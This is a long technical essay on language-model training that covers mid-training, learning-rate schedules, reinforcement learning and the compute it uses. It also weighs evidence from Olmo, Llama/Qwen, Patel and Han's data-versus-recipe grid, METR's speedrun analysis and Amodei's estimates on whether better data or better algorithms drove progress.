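Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. The curve's shape depends on the planned length of the run, so changing that length later is awkward. Olmo 3's developers planned the curve of their 7-billion-parameter model for 5 trillion tokens, then had to stretch its second half so that the whole curve covered 5.93 trillion.

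A constant-then-decay schedule keeps the learning rate level for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stage. The developer can start that stage from any saved checkpoint, and can run it several times with different text. Wang and colleagues trained three branches from each of their models, one on short worked answers, one on long ones and one on both. For each model, the shared stage used 200 billion tokens and each branch used 20 billion, for a total of 260 billion, whereas three separate runs would have used 660 billion. Because the branches share a starting model and differ only in their final training text, comparing them isolates the effect of that text.

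The learning rate before the decay affects the final model less than one might expect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes a test of four values, the highest four times the lowest. Higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates overtook them, in one pair only after well over 200 billion tokens. After 300 billion tokens, the developers lowered each model's learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four models ended with almost the same loss, and their average scores on nine multiple-choice tests ranged from 62.5 to 64.1. Comparing runs before the decay can therefore favour a setting with no lasting advantage.

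### What counts as mid-training

According to Wang and colleagues, the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* traces it to OpenAI and to a 2024 report on Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers were already running several stages of next-token training in sequence by 2020, before the term existed, and some still call the later stages continued pre-training.

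Like pre-training, mid-training usually teaches the model to predict every next token of a text, but it uses a much smaller, carefully chosen mixture of data, usually while the learning rate falls. The result is still a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning on example answers then uses far less text to turn the model into an assistant.

In practice, mid-training overlaps with fine-tuning. About 8% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is step-by-step reasoning and 6% is instructions with answers, both typical of fine-tuning data. The rest is web pages and PDFs (32%), code (20%), mathematics (19%) and questions with answers (14%). Some developers also use the training objective of fine-tuning during mid-training.

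Olmo 3's developers found one practical reason to keep the phases apart. Chat data normally contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In a small test of mid-training with these markers, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 49 to 0. With a chat layout written in ordinary text, it scored 46. The developers removed both the markers and the layout, and separated messages with line breaks.

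The boundary between pre-training and what follows it is no clearer. K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 12.3 trillion tokens and then went through four more stages. Those stages used 2.7 trillion tokens in total, or 18% of all its training tokens.

### Scores before and after

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares models of four sizes at the end of pre-training and at the end of mid-training.

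| Parameters | Average of ten tests | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31.9 → 43.7 | 3.3 → 43.8 | 11.1 → 16.1 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 → 62.9 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 27.4 → 31.0 |
| 13 billion | 58.9 → 68.3 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 31.2 → 35.1 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 → 73.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 38.5 → 43.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its mid-training consisted of three runs of 50 billion tokens each, and the developers averaged the resulting parameters. This raised the average score by 10 points with less than 4% more text.

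The gain varies widely between tests. GSM8K and DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, account for nearly two-thirds of the average. The developers had chosen the mathematical text to improve GSM8K. Based on the coefficient that Mertens and colleagues fitted for MMLU-Pro, the three larger models gained as much on that exam as they would from about 1.7 times as much compute. That is a large gain from so little text, but much smaller than the gain on GSM8K.

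A before-and-after comparison also combines the effect of the new text with that of the falling learning rate, which would have helped with any text. Olmo 3's developers separated the two effects with small trials. In a typical trial, they mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web pages, trained on the mixture while lowering the learning rate, and compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages under the same schedule. Such a run takes about 15 chip-days at the training speed of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the developers could run many, including 80 for mathematics alone.

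A smaller trial, on 5 billion tokens, tested synthetic reasoning text against web pages.

| Test | Web pages only | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.2 | 53.7 |

The choice of late text therefore has a large effect of its own on mathematics and code, while MMLU fell slightly.

The next table gives average scores for Olmo 3 on groups of tests, after pre-training, mid-training and long-context training in turn.

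| Tests | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 → 59.8 → 54.4 | 48.4 → 69.7 → 61.4 |
| Code | 19.8 → 31.9 → 30.6 | 29.8 → 39.7 → 39.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 → 67.2 → 66.4 | 72.3 → 75.6 → 74.3 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 → 78.2 → 78.2 | 80.6 → 85.7 → 85.6 |
| Other general questions | 68.5 → 71.3 → 72.5 | 76.1 → 79.4 → 79.7 |

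Part of the larger model's gain comes from averaging the models from two mid-training runs. They scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, while the averaged model scored 69.7. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that reuses the Olmo 3 data mixture. Its developers trained three versions on slightly different data mixtures, and the average of the three again outperformed each one.

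Leaked test questions could also inflate the gains, because models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Olmo 3's developers found whole test sets in their mid-training text, many of them in Flan, a public collection of instructions that the OLMo 2 mixture had also used. Removing the leaks lowered scores on DROP and several other tests, so OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP is suspect. The GSM8K gain looks safer, since Olmo 3 scored slightly higher on that test without the leaked questions.

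### What the late phases cost

A short phase can include only a limited amount of text, so text that improves one ability leaves less room for text that improves another. Olmo 3's developers trained on two deliberately lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens to see how much this tradeoff matters.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Other subjects, multiple choice | Other general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
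| Web pages, questions, instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code, reasoning, web pages | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Leaving out the questions and instructions raised scores on mathematics and code by 3 or 4 points, but lowered them by more than 7 on the other two groups. The final mixture scores close to the better result in both cases.

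Later phases can also undo earlier gains. Long-context training lowered Olmo 3's mathematics scores by 5 to 8 points, although two-thirds of the text in that phase came from the mid-training mixture. K2-V2 had the same problem during mid-training. Its mathematics score rose from 46.1 to 60.1 in the first stage after pre-training, while its score on general questions fell from 77.1 to 69.4. Three more stages brought the general score back only to 75.6.

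Factual knowledge is probably the most easily lost, because a fact that appears rarely in the early text may not appear in the late text at all. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 correctly answered 60% of a set of Jeopardy questions, compared with 71% for OLMo 2 at the same size. The developers attribute the slight decline in general knowledge to their emphasis on science and mathematics, but they also gave those subjects more weight in pre-training, so mid-training is only partly responsible.

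### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests. At each step the model writes several answers to every problem (16 in the OctoThinker runs), and the program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The update then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right answer counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, so training can favour any chain of steps that tends to end in a right answer, including long ones in which the model checks and corrects its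 own work.

The same training can succeed on one base model and fail on another. Wang and colleagues applied it to the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Qwen's answers grew longer at a reasonable pace, and its scores rose on every kind of problem. Llama gave a final answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

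Wang and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the two models' training data, so they gave Llama mid-training on mathematics before trying reinforcement learning again. Twenty billion tokens from either of two public collections of mathematical web pages improved the base model by similar amounts. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the higher-quality collection had improved significantly, while the other had gained little and was still repeating itself. Models given 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training also scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one given 100 billion did better afterwards. Ordinary tests of a base model can therefore miss much of what mid-training contributes.

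Worked answers helped most when they made up about 30% of the mixture, and a little general instruction data helped too. Long worked answers raised the final scores but made reinforcement learning unstable, with answers suddenly growing much longer. Wang and colleagues controlled this with a more explicit prompt and a length limit that rose in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. After the full 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched Qwen 2.5 in reinforcement learning.

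Most of the compute in this experiment went into mid-training. A 400-step run with the rising limit generates at most 3.2 billion tokens, about a seventieth of the mid-training text. The experiment covers only mathematics, but it shows that a weak base model can become a good one for reinforcement learning, though only after a lot of extra training.

### The controlled study

Nobody outside Meta or Alibaba knows exactly what Llama and Qwen were pre-trained on, so experiments on them can't show which ability came from which phase. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all of the text themselves. They trained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems, each built from a known chain of operations. The models were pre-trained on 10 billion tokens, with problems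 of 2 to 10 operations, and tested on problems of up to 20 operations.

The study measures how often a single attempt is right, which shows how reliable a model is, and how often at least one of 128 attempts is right, which shows whether it can solve the problem at all. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the first and left the second unchanged, so it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On longer problems it raised both, the second by as much as 42%, provided that the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered. This fits the reward arithmetic, since the model gets no learning signal from problems it always or never solves.

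Reinforcement learning also needed enough relevant examples in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story and varied the share of pre-training text made up of simple examples of that kind. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the share was zero or 0.1%, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

To compare mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal compute, they converted the latter into training tokens:

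token-equivalent cost ≈ 5/3 × problems × answers per problem × tokens per answer

The factor of 5/3 is consistent with the operation count behind 6ND. Generating a token takes a forward pass (2 operations per parameter), and learning from it takes a full training pass (6 operations per parameter). One more forward pass, probably to score the answer with an earlier copy of the model, brings the total to 10 operations per parameter, which is 5/3 of 6.

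On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a model trained with both phases did 10.8% better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The best split of the training budget depended on the goal. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the range the models trained on, single attempts were most accurate when reinforcement learning took 20% of the budget. On harder problems, an 80% share worked better.

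Two things weaken the comparison. The budgets may not have been equal, because by the formula the run with reinforcement learning alone (100 steps of 1,024 problems, with six answers of 2,048 tokens each) counts as 2.1 billion tokens, about twice the 1 billion in the run with mid-training alone. The models are also tiny and trained only on arithmetic. The general finding, that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities already present in some form, is more believable than the exact percentages, because the Llama experiments support it at a larger scale.

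Researchers haven't settled how early in training reasoning examples should appear. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier work on mid-training used small datasets and narrow tasks, so it remains unclear how to divide these examples among the phases. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper to support introducing reasoning examples early, so that later phases can amplify them.

### How much post-training is worth

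Ho and Berg estimate that the gain from reasoning models equals that from using about ten times as much compute in pre-training.

The open Olmo models show how much such a figure depends on the benchmark. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both have 32-billion-parameter versions, but Olmo 3 was pre-trained on fewer tokens, 5.5 trillion against 6.5 trillion. OLMo 2 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3.1 Think went through the long reinforcement learning in the schedule above. The last column divides the change in log-odds by 0.79, the amount that ten times more compute adds on MMLU-Pro.

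| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.6 | 80.6 | about 400,000× |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 12× |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 6× |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 0.4× |

These conversions are rough because each test has its own slope, and because better text and mid-training account for some of the change. But the range is far too wide for differences in slope to explain. The GPQA figure happens to be close to Ho and Berg's estimate. The AIME figure has no practical meaning, because nobody could train a plain model with 400,000 times the compute to check it. On PopQA, the newer model is worse.

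The closed models show the same pattern with less documentation. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest pre-training run when it came out. GPT-5 followed six months later and did much better on hard reasoning problems, apparently without a larger pre-training run. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, better data explains such gains more easily than algorithms that need larger runs to be useful. Reinforcement learning is another likely cause, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of better data without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

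### The compute that post-training uses

The largest developers don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the only firm figures come from open models. Training on long passages and post-training together took 124,000 chip-hours, about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's total. Olmo 3's 21-day extension of reinforcement learning alone took 12% as many chip-days as pre-training. Leading developers probably use a larger fraction. Both models are well behind the current frontier, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute.

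Chips are also only part of the cost. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and checking programs that a model trains on. The accounting identity has no factor for that work.

Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. If a plain model answers a question in 400 tokens and a reasoning model of the same size takes 8,000, each answer needs 20 times the computation. A plain model trained with ten times the compute would be about three times larger if that compute were divided in the best way between model size and training data. The reasoning model would still use about six times as much computation per answer as this larger model. For a model the size of Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP of training, 8,000 tokens take about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Roughly 18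 billion such answers would use the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that a tenfold larger training run would have added. A developer with a popular product may therefore save compute by training a bigger model, while a researcher with a few hard problems is much better off with longer reasoning.

The compute multiplier for reinforcement learning depends partly on the base model, although a compute multiplier is supposed to describe a method. With the same algorithm, problems and model size, reinforcement learning improved Qwen 2.5 a great deal but did almost nothing for Llama 3.2. After Llama was mid-trained on 220 billion tokens, reinforcement learning worked about as well on it as on Qwen.

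## Did better data or better models matter more?

In the Llama and Qwen experiments, the text a model was trained on determined how much the same algorithm could improve it. Better text may also explain much of the progress since GPT-2 that researchers credit to algorithms. Testing this requires changing the text and the model separately, but developers almost always change both at once.

DeepMind's Gopher shows why released models can't settle the question. A reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, compared Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher matched their HellaSwag scores with about a tenth of the compute, although it followed Kaplan's inefficient rule, and nothing in its published design explains the advantage. Byrnes suggested that the training text made the difference, since Gopher's collection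 contained 2.1 terabytes of books and the Pile, which the other two used, contains about 0.1 terabytes. But DeepMind may just as well have had better unpublished settings.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han (2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, ran the most direct test so far in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the OLMES experiment described in earlier sections. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked text with about 9 billion tokens, to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To draw curves of score against compute, they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and at least three random starting points for each run.

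At each compute budget, they tried several ways of splitting compute between model size and amount of training text, and kept the one with the lowest held-out loss. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and 2,048-token passages. They tuned the learning rates themselves for most recipes, but for OLMo 2 they used its developers' published settings for small models, which may favour it slightly.

They read the multipliers off the curves, using the smallest budget at which the new recipe or text matched the old one's score.

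| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The 15× is the yearly rate of 1.57 raised to the sixth power.

### Why 12 times 3.7 comes to 15

If the 12.0× gain from the 2025 text and the 3.7× gain from the 2025 recipe were independent, they would multiply to 44×, or 1.88× a year. Together they gave 15×. A developer who already has the 2025 text therefore gains only another 1.25× from the recipe, although the recipe alone gave 3.7×. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent. They note that the joint rate is not the product of the two separate rates, but they don't explain the gap.

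Noise probably explains only part of the gap, which is about 2.4 standard deviations wide on a logarithmic scale if the three estimates are independent. However, Patel and Han warn that their ranges for the model recipes are too narrow, because they tuned only the learning rate carefully.

Their evidence for independence is that, across the 49 combinations, a model in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in scores. That check is not sensitive enough to detect the overlap. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points, the new text alone adds 10.8 points and the new recipe alone adds 5.7, but the two together add 11.8 instead of 16.5. If the gains and the overlap build up evenly over the seven years, the missing 4.7 points account for only about 3% of the variance across the combinations, well within the 12% that the model leaves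 unexplained.

Even if the score gains from the new text and the new recipe add up exactly, their compute gains may not multiply. Suppose the two together add 16.5 points at the largest budget, but the combination gains 14 points from each tenfold increase in compute instead of 10. Its score then also drops faster as the budget shrinks, and a 15-fold cut brings it back to the old score, since 16.5/14 is 1.18 powers of ten. Better text can steepen the curve in this way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, doubling the text added 4.8 points with the better dataset and 3.2 with the weaker one.

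Improving the data and improving the model may also fix the same problem. Gradients jumped suddenly when Patel and Han trained their version of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile, so a change that stabilizes training could help more on messy text than on clean text.

Whatever its cause, the overlap has little effect on how the credit is divided. The Shapley division gives the text a factor of 7.0 and the recipe a factor of 2.15, so the text gets 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 66% if the overlap is ignored. The overlap affects the total more, because multiplying the two headline figures overstates six years of progress by a factor of three.

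### A hundredth of GPT-2's compute

The largest runs in the experiment used about a hundredth of GPT-2's training compute and about a twenty-millionth of the compute used in today's largest runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

At that size, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, divided by the same rule, would repeat them nearly 3,000 times, and no amount of compute would let such a model match one trained on the modern web. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the benefit of newer collections' larger size. It probably also overstates the benefit of their filtering, since strict filters help less as runs grow. Patel and Han expect the Pile, which did worse than OpenWebText in their tests, to overtake it in larger runs because it holds more text.

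The setup also excludes the largest known gains from model design. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't count. Each recipe gets its best division of compute between model size and data, which removes the penalty of Kaplan's rule. OLMo 2 uses neither a mixture of experts, which saves perhaps 2–3×, nor Muon, which saves perhaps 1.5–2×. If both savings fully multiplied the 3.7×, the gain from the model side would reach 11× to 22×, about as much as the gain from better text or more. That estimate is probably too high, because gains overlap and a mixture of experts may save little in a model this small. Still, the answer depends on which recipe represents 2025.

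The data side is incomplete too. Most of the collections were selected from Common Crawl, so the 12× figure measures the effect of choosing better among the same pages. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, expert-written examples or new sources.

The result also depends on the choice of first and last years, because the yearly rates use only those two. The Pile and GPT-NeoX both scored below older rivals at the largest budget, and Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get their multipliers. If the comparison had started with the Pile, the collection for 2020, the gain from text would have been larger than 12× over a shorter time.

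One reader of the article argued that the comparison should have used perplexity, the usual measure for pre-trained models. That wouldn't improve the experiment, because perplexity would favour whichever collection resembled the test text. But OLMES also rewards some kinds of text more than others, and a test of programming or hard problems might rank the collections quite differently.

### Progress on fixed text

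Model changes account for much more of the progress in contests that hold the training text fixed. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors use eight H100 chips to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

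Much of this speedup came from catching up with existing techniques. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7× of the speedup, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest, including Muon, gave 1.6×. One record came from adopting a newly released attention library, which made training 30% faster without any new idea about models. Gains of this kind shorten training without reducing the FLOP it uses.

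Estimates that count FLOP are lower but still well above Patel and Han's. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year with text and model size held fixed, and METR cites Whitfill and Gundlach for rates of 1.6 to 1.7× a year since GPT-2. These rates compound to between 17× and 24× over six years, so model changes alone would have saved more compute than Patel and Han found for text and models together.

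The difference comes partly from what people were optimizing. Contestants spent nearly two years tuning a model of about 124 million parameters for one target, while OLMo 2's developers needed a recipe that would still work when training on trillions of tokens. METR cautions that some small-scale tricks probably won't carry over to large models, although Muon did, to GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The contest record also includes only the ideas that worked, and contestants could check every change against the same target. Finally, the target was loss on fixed text, so better prediction of ordinary web pages counted in full, even though it may do little for scores on multiple-choice questions.

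For small runs, the gain from better models since GPT-2 is therefore between about 4× and 20×, and the 12× gain from text falls within that range. The evidence supports only the claim that data contributed more among the recipes and collections that open developers published.

### Designs that made larger runs possible

Patel and Han themselves warn against treating 3.7× as the value of model research. They think the main contribution of that research was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. They compare progress in model design to the change from sailboats to container ships, which aren't necessarily faster but carry thousands of tons and stay upright in rough water.

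Patel and Han argue that a small model needs carefully chosen text, while a large one also has room for mediocre text and can even be hurt by strict selection. Developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model needs less compute for each answer. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would be trained on 200 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the size of DCLM-Baseline.

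This reading is plausible, but confirming it would require an old design to fail at a size where a newer one works. Apart from the GPT-3 recipe's trouble with the Pile, the grid's runs were too small to show such failures. Patel and Han suggest repeating the experiment at larger scales to see whether the gains from text or those from models grow faster. They also note that if pre-training progress consists mostly of loading more text, it could stall when the text runs out, unless synthetic text can fill the gap.

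### Millidge's argument

Before anyone ran the grid, Beren Millidge proposed a similar test in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe with the same compute, each on both the Pile and the text used to train Alibaba's Qwen 3. He expected the choice of text to account for most of the difference, but said he based this on experience in the field rather than detailed data.

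He starts from the fact that forecasters subtract the effect of compute from progress and call the rest algorithmic, although the rest includes better text. This is correct for estimates that use benchmark scores, but not for Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which used loss on fixed collections of text. As Byrnes points out, better training text does little to lower that loss, so data can't be the main explanation for the estimated halving time of about eight months.

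Millidge then argues that few algorithms had a large effect. He names reinforcement learning on checkable answers and mid-training as the main exceptions, and both depend heavily on the text or problems they use. He considers finer-grained experts, query-key normalization and perhaps Muon minor. The speedrun results make this premise look too strong, since many minor changes can add up.

His main example is Qwen 3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that are closer to the skills people test. But a larger dataset means more training compute for a model of the same size, and Qwen 3 also had reinforcement learning that Llama 2 lacked. The comparison shows that the basic architecture matters less than people might assume, but it doesn't isolate the effect of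 text quality.

The last premise is that laboratories spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at about $1 billion each, mostly from the large laboratories. He guesses that this spending grows as fast as spending on compute, but admits that he lacks the figures to show it. The spending is evidence that laboratories expect data to pay off, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves.

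Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues by elimination that better data accounts for most of the gain in software efficiency. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs do not differ enough to explain such a gap. The article attributes some of the gain to changes that help more at scale, but it also questions whether the numbers fully add up. The grid supports that doubt, because public text and public recipes together saved a factor of 15 over about the same period, which leaves nearly all of the million unexplained. Synthetic text, post-training and the effects of scale could explain part of the rest, and the tenfold rate may be too high.

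People also disagree about whether some gains come from data or from algorithms. One reader of Byrnes's essay would count synthetic text as an algorithmic gain because a better method produces it, and compared it to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from its own games. The same reader noted that problems written for reinforcement learning would have been useless before the training method existed. The Shapley division can split the credit in such cases, but only if somebody measures each part without the other.

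### Gains on the test

Millidge compares recent progress to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, which many researchers attribute partly to greater familiarity with the kind of thinking the tests require. He also compares a child who has prepared for an exam since birth with one who grew up in the jungle. The first child does far better on the exam, despite having no more natural ability, but is worse at surviving in the jungle. He suggests that Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen 3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the habits of spammers.

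Training on text aimed at a test can raise a model's score for several reasons. In the worst case, the text contains the questions and the model has memorized the answers. It is slightly better if the model has learned the test's format. The large MMLU gain from Nvidia's question-and-answer rewrites seems to come mostly from this, because the CORE score hardly moved. The model may also have learned the subject. If it solves new mathematics problems because it has read a great deal of mathematics, it can do mathematics, even if it has become worse at something else.

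Millidge doesn't think the lost skills matter, because hardly anyone wants a model that knows about old spam. That is reasonable, but a data multiplier may hold only for the skills tested. A model trained on the new text might answer school-level questions as well as one trained with 12 times the compute, yet do worse at legal research or casual conversation. More compute tends to raise scores on most tests at once, so calling a data gain "12× effective compute" suggests a broader improvement than the experiment measured.

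The source of the gains also affects whether they can continue. Millidge sees buying worked examples from experts as a return to the expert systems of earlier AI research, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. He now expects human-level AI to take somewhat longer, because a system that needs such examples for every skill still learns poorly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that filtering and rewriting have so far moved training text closer to the best work of human experts, and that going beyond that level will be harder because no better text exists to copy. It expects a one-time slowdown, but concedes that the text is already near expert level in many subjects, and that the effect is probably small if progress in those subjects hasn't slowed.

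Automated research might speed up data work. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in text collections are the kind an automated researcher could find by training small models on different text and comparing the results.

### The nanochat check

Byrnes divides progress into learning algorithms, methods for handling long passages, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that can't be expressed as efficiency. He checked this account against nanochat, Karpathy's open program for training small chat models, which matches GPT-2's CORE score at about 1/600 of the cost. He splits that saving into four factors. The factor for cheaper hardware is based on a measured trend of 30% yearly improvement over seven years, and the other three are guesses.

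Published details of the run allow a partial check. Documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, at roughly $3 per chip-hour. The chips therefore ran at about half their peak speed. GPT-2's compute is less certain, so the table shows two cases. One uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens, and the other assumes that GPT-2's chips ran at an ordinary 40% of peak.

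| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens | GPT-2's chips ran at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More peak operations per dollar | 6× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Optimizations (higher utilization) | 2.5× | 4.5× | 1.2× |
| Algorithms and text (fewer FLOP) | 5 × 8 = 40× | 21× | 75× |

Byrnes's 40× for algorithms and text together falls between the two cases, so his total is reasonable, but his division of it into 5 and 8 is still a guess. He ranked text first because GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, and because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning rather than how well a model predicts ordinary text.

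The token counts support him to some extent. At about half a million tokens per step, the documented run processed roughly 9 billion tokens, and its FLOP total implies about 0.8 billion parameters. GPT-2 had nearly twice as many parameters and, by Karpathy's figure, processed eleven times as many tokens. Most of the saving in FLOP therefore came from processing fewer tokens. Part of that reduction may have nothing to do with data quality, since GPT-2 went through its dataset about ten times and a model learns less from each repetition.

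A later change to nanochat comes closer to isolating the effect of the training text. In March 2026, Karpathy and another contributor replaced the dataset with Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the training time on nanochat's leaderboard fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37× speedup. The two preceding records, which introduced 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches, together gave a 1.10× speedup. The model trained on ClimbMix had a slightly lower CORE score (0.2571 against 0.2602), so some of the time saved came from stopping closer to GPT-2's 0.2565. Even so, switching to a dataset that was already public helped more than either of the other changes.

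Byrnes says he wrote his account quickly and outside his expertise. After readers commented, he raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule, from 3–5× to 10×. One of those readers had listed more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek's and Kimi's models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and claimed that the field had produced over 40. A co-author of their paper replied that it deliberately covers only the years up to 2023.

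### Amodei's fourfold estimate

The largest rate that Byrnes disputes comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find compute multipliers, often around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. A 2020 paper by his team had put the yearly gain from algorithms at 1.68×. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4×, noting that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware. He used the 4× rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not unusual. He reasoned that if costs fall fourfold in a year and the model was about 2× behind the best American models on the scaling curve, a training cost one-eighth of theirs would be on trend.

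Byrnes found this hard to believe. Fourfold gains each year for the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers would multiply to about 16,000, and even a lenient reading gives at least 3,000. Byrnes could find nothing like that among published algorithms, so he suspects double counting. The gains in his example of recovered utilization are already part of the growth in compute. New number formats raise the same problem. If a new chip handles shorter numbers quickly and engineers make training work with them, the price might fall by a factor of 1.3. An outside observer would record that as cheaper hardware. If Anthropic also records it as an algorithmic gain, multiplying the hardware and algorithmic gains counts the 1.3 twice, giving 1.69.

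Readers offered two defences of Amodei's 4× a year. The first was that he gave it as the rate at the time of writing, not as a constant. On his own figures, a yearly rate that climbed steadily from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in early 2025 would multiply to about 120 over five years, which is far more plausible than thousands. Byrnes doubted that progress had sped up so much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. The second defence was that compute multipliers obviously include better data, since a program does the filtering. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording points to architecture and hardware efficiency, but Amodei gives those only as examples of ideas, so his wording doesn't exclude data.

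Amodei's definition removes part of the disagreement. He measures a multiplier by the money it saves, so it is correct to combine cheaper chips, fuller use of chips, better designs and better text into one rate. But multiplying the 4× by the growth in training compute counts cheaper chips twice, because that growth already includes them. With compute growing fivefold a year and hardware improving 1.3-fold, this double counting gives 20× a year instead of about 15×. After five years, the overstatement is nearly fourfold.
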